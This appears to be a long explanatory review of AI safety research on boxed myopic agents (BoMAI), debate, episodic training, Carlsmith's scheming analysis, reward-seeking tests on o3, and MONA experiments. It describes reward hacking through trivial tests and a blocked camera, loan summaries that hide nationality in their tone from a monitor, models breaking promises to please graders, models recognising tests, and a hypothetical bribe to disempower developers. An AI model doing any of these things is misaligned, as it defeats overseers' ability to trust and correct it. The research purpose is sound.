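Recent experiments test a weaker claim, that debate helps judges choose true answers. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

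Before the debate, 41.3% of judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The single adviser is closer to BoMAI's usual arrangement, except that BoMAI would choose the more persuasive side. Debate therefore seems to help, but the debate group had started lower, and more than four in ten of its judges were still wrong afterwards. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined the judges' answers after the debate, weighting confident ones more heavily, which favours Cohen's idea of sending in a team.

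*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported higher accuracy on claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges reached 70.1%, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Carro and colleagues found no such general benefit for AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant.

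The critic's quality may explain some of these differences. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In some trials, a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer also addressed the judge. This improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge tended to repeat those claims without checking them in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

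A second copy of BoMAI would probably be a much better critic than any operator. Checking the critic's claims is harder, because the operator may not understand the subject well enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models do better on the honest side of a debate, while performance on the deceptive side stays about constant. But Elasky and colleagues, summarising its results, write that oversight by debate still succeeds less often as the overseen system becomes stronger.

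BoMAI would train against its judge, but the debaters in all of these studies had not. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters this way, adding a critic to their mathematics experiment whose reward was 1 minus that of the model that wrote the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed high for many more training steps. Rewards based on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers.

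This is the best evidence that Cohen's suggestion could work, but the critic needed a restriction. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate would probably teach the models to exploit the judge without such restrictions. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point. The judge was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how a human judge would fare against debaters trained on that person's decisions.

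### Automatic checks

For some tasks, such as writing code or designing proteins, an automatic test can replace the human judge, so BoMAI gains no reward by sounding convincing.

Even occasional checks would help. Suppose the operator can test 6% of answers, chosen at random, and every false answer that is tested fails. The false answer in the first example then has an expected reward of 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893, slightly less than the 0.90 for the correct one. But the test has to finish before the episode ends, and it has to measure what people want, since a protein might pass its test and still be poisonous.

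Many tasks have no such test. Approval that an overseer gives before seeing the results can be used for more of these tasks, but it too depends on the overseer's judgment.

### Reward for better predictions

Cohen began the project with a different plan for getting true answers, which treated an answer as true if it helped a person make accurate predictions. The operator would read BoMAI's answer and then receive a randomly chosen question about the world, such as whether a certain compound suppresses a certain protein. He would make a prediction before leaving the room. People would later find out what was true and score his prediction, and BoMAI's reward would depend on the score.

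Suppose someone who believes the correct answer predicts correctly 80% of the time, someone who believes the false one 40%, and someone who believes neither 50%. With the same chances of acceptance as before, the correct answer leads to a correct prediction 77% of the time and the false one about 41%. BoMAI would choose the correct answer even though the false one is more persuasive.

Cohen saw two difficulties. If the score simply counted the operator's correct predictions, BoMAI could tell him that whatever a question mentions will not work, because most things don't. If 5% of compounds work, this advice would make him right 95% of the time. A better scoring rule would give credit only for predictions that beat that general expectation. BoMAI might also ignore the operator's request. If he wanted a cure for cancer, it might teach him economics instead, because he had larger gaps in his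 knowledge there. Choosing prediction questions related to his request would make this less likely.

The larger difficulty is that people determine the reward after the door opens, which the published design forbids. Cohen's safeguard limited BoMAI to world-models in which the true outcome does not depend on its answer, so it would have no incentive to influence the outcome.

But those world-models could be false. Suppose BoMAI's answer convinces the operator that a bank will fail. He predicts the failure, leaves the room and warns his friends. They withdraw their money, and the bank fails. BoMAI did not plan this, but it receives a high reward for an answer that was true only because the operator believed it. The theorems would not apply either, because they require the true world-model to be among the hypotheses. Questions about chemistry avoid most of this problem, since the operator's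 beliefs do not change how a compound behaves. Cohen had not worked on the idea for some time and said he didn't have much confidence that it would work.

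## Whether training in episodes produces an agent that cares only about the episode

BoMAI cares only about the current episode because its designers wrote that limit into its planner. Today's language models have no such limit written into them. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Their aims, if they have any, depend on how training set those weights.

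### What training rewards and what a network learns

In policy gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, a network attempts a task many times and a person or program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If four attempts at a programming problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the algorithm makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. The scores affect the network only through this adjustment. The restriction to one episode is therefore a property of the training algorithm, and the network's aims may not be restricted in the same way.

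An example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how an agent can learn a different goal from the intended one. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Reaching the coin and reaching that place had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour either goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

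A longer horizon can go unnoticed in the same way. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines training a model to get as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn exactly that goal, or the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If nothing it does in those ten minutes affects how many coins it can get later, both goals produce the same behaviour and the same reward.

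In the earlier ten-timestep example, BoMAI earned 8 whether or not it planted an idea for the operator to act on later, so it had no reason to prefer either. A network with a goal beyond the episode would plant the idea every time, and training would not discourage this, because both answers earn 8. The sealed door of BoMAI's room removes the reward for outside influence, but this is enough only if the learner's sole goal is reward within the episode.

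### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two things that people call an episode. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. Nothing that happens after this period affects the weight updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, but it may be as short as ten minutes.

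What someone calls an episode need not match the incentivized episode, the period over which training rewards a model for the results of its calculations. Developers train language models to predict the next word or part of a word, and the calculations a model makes at one word also feed into its later predictions. As Carlsmith understands it, training therefore also rewards calculations that help with later words, so the incentivized episode is longer than one prediction, even if someone calls each prediction an episode.

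Training in episodes often does produce an agent that cares only about the episode. According to a comment in the forum thread *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?*, most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward per episode, usually with no optimisation across episodes. Carlsmith gives a case in which each day's agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If the previous day's agent gave, taking earns 11 and giving earns 10. If it didn't, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0. An algorithm that compares actions within a day finds taking better by 1 in both cases, so it reinforces taking and never credits the previous day's gift for the extra 10 units.

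Carlsmith was less sure about algorithms that reinforce behaviour in proportion to how far the reward exceeds expectations. A day that begins with a gift goes better than expected no matter what the agent does, so the algorithm might reinforce whatever tends to produce such days. He thought people would have to examine each training process in detail and also run experiments.

### How an outer loop brings back a longer horizon

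Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already run such an experiment. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a learner changing the data it will receive later, as when a news recommender changes its readers' interests. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

In their test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did one step earlier:

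| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the reward at the current step, so each step works like a separate episode and the learner should defect. Learners trained with an ordinary policy gradient algorithm almost always defected.

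They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune a learning algorithm's settings. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then varies the settings at random. Suppose one learner still mostly cooperates while another mostly defects. At the end of the interval, the cooperator's latest reward is about 0 and the defector's about −½, so the outer loop tends to discard the defector and copy the cooperator. The inner algorithm keeps pushing every learner towards defection, but the outer loop favours those that have moved least. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating even though the reward was unchanged, and shorter intervals made this more common.

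Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared the learners after every step, using only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago. Its current reward then includes the benefit of that earlier action, and the comparison credits the benefit to its current policy.

To check this explanation, they tried Q-learning without any outer loop. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Carlsmith reprints another set of five runs, in which it did so twice. The payoffs suggest how this cooperation can last. While the learner mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns ½, so its estimate for defection rises until it switches. Repeated defection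 then earns −½ each time, and that estimate soon falls below the one for cooperation, which has hardly changed.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. With swapping, cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. However, it still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and an outer loop that acted after every step.

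The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender predicted which news articles people would click. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and how much they used the service depended on their interest in that topic. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training changed their readers more at the same accuracy.

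The learners in the prisoner's dilemma had no plans and no concept of the future, and in the policy gradient version a single number determined each learner's behaviour. Yet selection alone produced behaviour that served later steps. BoMAI has no outer loop, but a company that trained many practical versions of it and kept whichever satisfied operators best over several months would add one.

Carlsmith expects outer loops, such as researchers trying out various algorithms and keeping the ones that work, to exert much weaker pressure than the main training algorithm in many cases. He is probably right, but even weak pressure can determine the choice between behaviours that earn the same reward within the episode, such as answering honestly with or without a planted idea.

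### How longer-term aims could arise anyway

Even if training exerts no pressure across episodes, Carlsmith sees two ways in which a model might come to care about what happens later.

An agent trained in episodes might learn a goal without a time limit. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting it solved, and keep that goal after the five minutes are up. An agent may also measure time in words or simulated steps, which need not correspond to the hours over which training responds to its actions. Or it may begin with a loose collection of habits and impulses and later organise them into a coherent long-term goal, as some people do when they reflect on ethics.

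Alternatively, training might create a long-term goal because the goal improves the model's score. A model that understands its training may see that developers will change its goals if it scores badly. If it also cares about the distant future, it has a reason to score well now. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

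He also gives reasons to doubt both accounts. Acting on a long-term goal usually reduces the model's reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem some day, it scores badly and training discourages the behaviour. Developers can set up such temptations on purpose, for example by offering the coin collector 5 coins now or 50 after the episode and training it not to choose the 50. This stops working once the model understands what the developers are doing, because it may then take the 5 coins to protect its goal.

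Another difficulty is that training may not be able to create a long-term goal gradually, even if having that goal would improve the score. The algorithm changes the weights in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Making a model's horizon slightly longer may not improve the reward if the model still cannot expect to escape further training within that time. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. A tiny change to the man's synapses seems unlikely to make him care above all about the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rely heavily on this comparison, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve across billions of weights are often wrong.

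He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. He thought shorter tasks would reduce the risk. This is one person's judgment from 2023, and it covers only schemers, though a model could also care about later events without using its training performance to gain power.

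### What trained systems turn out to pursue

Recent experiments test what networks have learned to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then placed each network in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

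The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not determined what they should do with most of these pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had left out when calculating the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' choices also reflected more than the goal from their latest training. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, and after training on a second goal, they still valued features of the first that the second lacked.

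These agents were tiny, and the experiment did not test how far into the future their aims extended. But it shows that a network can pursue coherent aims that its latest reward did not specify. If developers trained a language model on longer tasks and then on short episodes, they could not assume that the short episodes had replaced its earlier aims.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied much larger systems in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether models pursue their grader's approval or what their developers intend. Normally nobody can tell from a model's behaviour, because the grader rewards what the developers want. So the team gave models false beliefs in which the grader's approval and the developers' intent conflicted.

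Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that insists on honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished at all costs. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

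The team tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. When it kept its promise in the second case, it went against what it believed the leadership wanted. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A test involving falsifying reports produced a similar pattern.

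The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training and 14 kinds of task, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices among the other three changed much less. The trend was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

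Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose training by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, though on three of four kinds of task the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The main weaknesses are that the upward trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the invented documents might have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders.

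### What the grader results could mean

In the early version of o3, beliefs about the grader made only a modest difference, which fits fairly well with the earlier objection that reward shapes a program without becoming its goal. The late version fits Cohen's reply that a program very good at collecting reward is probably trying to collect it. The objection and the reply may each be right about a different stage of training.

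A network that wanted only its grader's approval for the current task would be the nearest trained equivalent of BoMAI. The results do not show that the late version of o3 is such a network. The team's follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, acknowledges that the results also fit a model that pleases its graders to achieve something else later. The team thinks current models probably have no such ulterior motive, and suggests testing for one by changing a model's beliefs about whether the grader can help or hinder its long-term goals. A model that wants approval for its own sake should behave the same either way.

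The results also don't show how far ahead a model seeks approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that cares about the return on a single action but typically behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. Its horizon would be shorter than BoMAI's. A model might also care about the rewards of every copy that shares its weights, which would make its horizon much longer.

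In another post, Redwood Research considers whether distant parties could influence a model that seeks reward. A rival country might promise to reward the model retroactively if it helped to disempower its developers. The author finds it "worryingly likely" that such promises would work, even on a model shaped only by immediate rewards. In BoMAI's room, such a promise would have the same effect as the storage model. It would give the network a reason to influence events outside the room, even though the operator had already entered its reward and training had never rewarded outside influence.

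It is also possible that the late version of o3 has no general aim of this kind. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of task. Programming tasks usually come with automatic tests, and a model may have learned to look for a grader there without doing so elsewhere. This interpretation is the least worrying, but also the furthest from BoMAI, which maximises reward in every situation.

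### Before the proof could apply to a network

BoMAI's proof assumes a planner that chooses its actions only for reward in the current episode. To apply the proof to a trained network, someone would first have to show that the network does the same, including in situations that never occurred in training. Good behaviour in training would not show this, because two goals can produce identical behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this problem. An agent that has learned a goal its developers did not intend may pursue it in a new situation and remain just as capable.

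Developers could test for the difference by giving the network a choice between two texts that earn the same reward, only one of which would affect events outside the room. A network that cared only about the episode should have no consistent preference for the text with outside effects. But a network that recognised the test could hide its preference. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 was told what the grader and the user each preferred, treated the contrast between their preferences as a test, and wrote code the way the user preferred. This is one reason they changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

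Evidence from inside the network would be harder to fake. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. However, detecting awareness of a grader does not show whether the network wants the grader's approval, or for how long.

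Developers would also have to show that the incentivized episode in training ends before the door opens, and that no outer loop selects networks based on what happens afterwards.

All this would show only that the network resembles BoMAI's planner. The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious also depends on its world-model, which it selects from an explicit set of hypotheses after penalising each for the memory it uses. A network has no such set, and its predictions about the operator are mixed up with everything else in its weights. Someone would have to find the part of the network that predicts reward, show that it becomes accurate, and show that training penalises memory heavily enough to exclude anything like the storage model.

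Developers could avoid the question of the network's horizon by writing the planner themselves and training a network only to predict observations and rewards. The planner would then, by definition, maximize reward only within the current episode, as BoMAI's does. But the developers would still not know what the network had learned, and it might contain goal-directed agents of the kind that Dai and Christiano feared in BoMAI's world-models.

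## How short-horizon training with approval works in experiments

Developers cannot yet show that a trained network's goals are limited to the current episode, but they can choose which results count toward each action's reward in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon this way, without a sealed room. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step of a task separately and replaces the rewards from later steps with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be.

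The idea goes back to the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano described in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped this would make design mistakes less dangerous, since careless ratings would produce a careless agent, while a wrongly specified goal may produce one that pursues that goal with all its ability.

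### The two training rules

Suppose a task has T steps and r(i) is the reward at step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the action at step i credit for

r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T),

sometimes with less weight on later rewards. MONA gives it credit for

r(i) + A(i),

where A(i) is the overseer's approval. This is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and she makes it without seeing what happens next.

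The network still performs the whole task. Developers then split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary policy gradient algorithm on each step separately. Each reward therefore trains the action taken at that step and has no effect on earlier actions.

In an illustrative example, a network writes tests for a program in step one and the program in step two. The overseer can tell whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for step two is the share of the network's own tests that the program passes.

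| Tests in step one | Approval of the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary credit for step one | MONA credit for step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they make full marks easy in step two. MONA reinforces the thorough ones as long as the overseer likes them slightly more, even if she doesn't realise that trivial tests are the first half of a cheat. If the network stumbles on the whole cheat under MONA, the reward of 1.0 strengthens only the way it wrote the program, not its choice of tests.

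Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using the same kind of causal diagram as BoMAI's designers. At each step, a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary learner has one on all of them. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading its overseer, but it has only one action to do so, while BoMAI has a whole episode to influence its operator.

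### Programs that pass their own tests

The first experiment used the two steps in the example. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and the tasks were short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, because without this instruction it solved the problems too well for training to improve it. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of the same model graded them for validity and correctness but not coverage. It then wrote a program, whose reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers trained ten models with each method, using the same feedback for both.

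Ordinary training and MONA both improved the programs over the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, ordinary training had taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned a fixed value. Models trained this way earned more measured reward than MONA's but did worse on good held-out tests. MONA's models kept improving, and for the sorting problem they called Python's sorting function.

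In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025) questioned how much of this result MONA explains. Trivial tests can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks, and MONA would not discourage them. Lindner agreed that the result would then depend on what the model tended to write anyway. He thought the grader also slightly favored thorough tests, although its instructions did not mention them. The team had not run the experiment without that preference. Lindner considered the preference realistic, since even a person who judges tests badly would find ten copies of one test odd.

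Both methods used the same grader, so the grader's preference can't explain why only ordinary training produced the cheat. But it probably helps explain why MONA's tests were good. If the overseer in the example gave trivial tests 0.95 because they are easier to check, MONA would teach the network to write trivial tests, and then programs that did no more than pass them.

The penalty on length also matters because it discourages a cheat that MONA does nothing to prevent. In step two alone, a model can write a special case for each test, and the researchers sometimes saw this happen. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would lower the reward by 0.8, which is most of the reward for passing every test. Lindner argued that developers can find and fix such cheats more easily when they fit into one step, because the model has fewer ways to mislead them.

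### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

In the second experiment, the same model decided on invented loan applications. Cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality (English or Welsh) predicted it every time. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. In step one, the model summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality. In step two, the model saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

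A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Models trained with MONA ended up at about that level, while ordinary training produced nearly perfect scores. In both cases, the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary training had taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Across the applications, changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary models' scores but left MONA's about the same.

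The researchers also had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions from the trained model's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the summaries were influencing any reader that responded to their tone. Later, the trained model did clearly better than the copy. It had learned to coordinate its summaries and decisions, which is the kind of cheating that MONA is meant to prevent.

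In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The penalty therefore can't have taught it to hide the information, though the reward for correct decisions still encouraged it to pass the information on.

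### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment allowed longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so if the intended task takes 6 moves and cheating takes 20, the agent gets 0.94 for doing the task and 1.80 for cheating.

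The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the best behaviour for any horizon. They took the approval from a policy that did the task as intended. With a horizon of one move, the agent also did the task as intended, and with longer horizons it cheated more often. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, the agent got good results without cheating at some horizons.

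They also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data they released. After ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures are not an independent replication.

Another test started with a network that always cheated. MONA removed the behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded most, and doesn't just keep the network from discovering the cheat. However, the approval came from a perfect solution to the true task, and an overseer wouldn't have one for a task she needed an AI system to solve.

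A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at tiny prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling through the size of their opening bids, but always went back to competing, as they also did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training setup. The three successful experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent cheating where ordinary training produces it, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

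### Approval that depends on results

The researchers also tried basing approval of the loan summaries on what actually happened afterward instead of on a guess. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval. Training still counted only one step, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision.

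Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves actions that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. She relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the reward she gets.
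5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which makes MONA the same as ordinary training.

The main language-model experiments used the second method, and the frozen copy was a version of the fourth. The third method, a prediction market, can fail even if nobody finishes the task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the cheat without recognizing it.

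Keeping approval independent of results rules out one defense against flattery. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to show overseers the simulated results of an AI system's advice, so that the overseers are harder to flatter. This addresses cheating within a single step, but it makes approval depend on results and so can bring back cheating across several steps. Farquhar and colleagues would instead use other methods against flattery.

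Heath tested approval from classifiers trained on examples. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run on the camera task, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. Heath makes the same point and attributes the poor performance mainly to short training, since that run lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. Most of the results also come from single runs. The second classifier can learn to predict cheating only after someone has recognised it in the examples, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise it.

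### How far the overseer can see

A MONA agent learns long plans only to the extent that its overseer can see the value of each step. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because an overseer would not have approved of it. They accept this loss because the same restriction excludes harmful plans that nobody understands. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring instead.

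The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. Suppose the expert's next move would lead to a total reward of 6, while another move would lead to 6.5 if she took over afterwards. The agent chooses the other move, and it may improve on her choice again at the next step.

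But to get approval that accurate, developers would probably have to let the expert finish the task and record her reward, which is the fourth method on the list. The theorem is also about measured reward, which MONA's designers assume nobody should fully trust. It is safer for the overseer to only predict, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

Richard Ngo raised a different problem in a 2020 post on myopic training that Filan put to Lindner. To judge one action, an overseer has to imagine what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because she imagines the finished book selling well. She doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. Training then reinforces the first step of a harmful plan, even though the agent is rewarded at each step only for that step's approval. The objection seems right, because MONA relies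 on the overseer's forecast to exclude bad plans and so can't exclude one that she mistakes for a good one.

In *MONA*, a forum post about the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also acknowledge that there are no guarantees. The steps of a cheat might happen to be the ones that look best to people. Or the network might have a goal that extends beyond the current step, and choose an action that commits its later steps to that goal. MONA does not reward this, but as with training in episodes, the network's goal may differ from its reward.

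Under the post, a commenter asked whether training on approval would produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. Someone replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, she can approve going back at the next step, so the agent may be inefficient but not useless. They also recommended showing her the immediate result of each click. This approach is reasonable for errors that an ordinary person can see and undo, but it doesn't help with a plan that looks good at every step.

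### MONA and BoMAI compared

| | BoMAI | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One episode | Usually one step |
| Why later events bring no gain | The room stays sealed until the rewards are fixed | Training gives no credit for later rewards |
| What its designers proved | It eventually earns as much as its mentor and, on a further assumption about memory, probably becomes unambitious | Its objective gives no control incentive on later steps, and with exact approval it earns at least as much as an expert |
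| What experiments measured | Whether agents for larger simulated tasks use wider networks | Cheating and true performance on three small tasks |
| What the overseer must do | Give rewards that reflect the task, before leaving the room | Predict the value of each step without relying on its results |

BoMAI's guarantees cover what an idealised agent comes to believe and do, while MONA's theorem about incentives covers only what training rewards. But developers can run MONA, and its experiments directly compare its true performance with that of ordinary training.

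MONA's overseer has a harder job than BoMAI's operator because she has to judge each step before she sees where it leads, while he can judge a whole conversation before he enters a reward. This lets her approve steps in tasks whose results will take years to appear, though BoMAI's operator could also reward a proposal before seeing its results.

MONA also relies on its developers to keep an action's real consequences from affecting its approval, which BoMAI's room does physically. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to take a long time, even an entire research project. Suppose an agent sends an email and a team then spends a month deciding whether it was a useful step. During that month, the email might lead someone to mislead the team or change the stored approval. Training would then reinforce sending the email, even though it counted only one step. This is another form of the storage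 model's plan, except that the agent can learn it without a false belief. Farquhar and colleagues' rule that approval must not depend on real consequences forbids this, and developers could enforce the rule by collecting the approval before the email goes out.

BoMAI's designers could also use MONA's short horizon inside its room. BoMAI's theorems apply to episodes of any fixed length, so the designers could make each episode a single exchange and have the operator reward every text for how useful he expects it to be. BoMAI would then have no reason to spend its first nine replies winning his trust and exploit it in the tenth, though it would still have a reason to make each reply as persuasive as possible.
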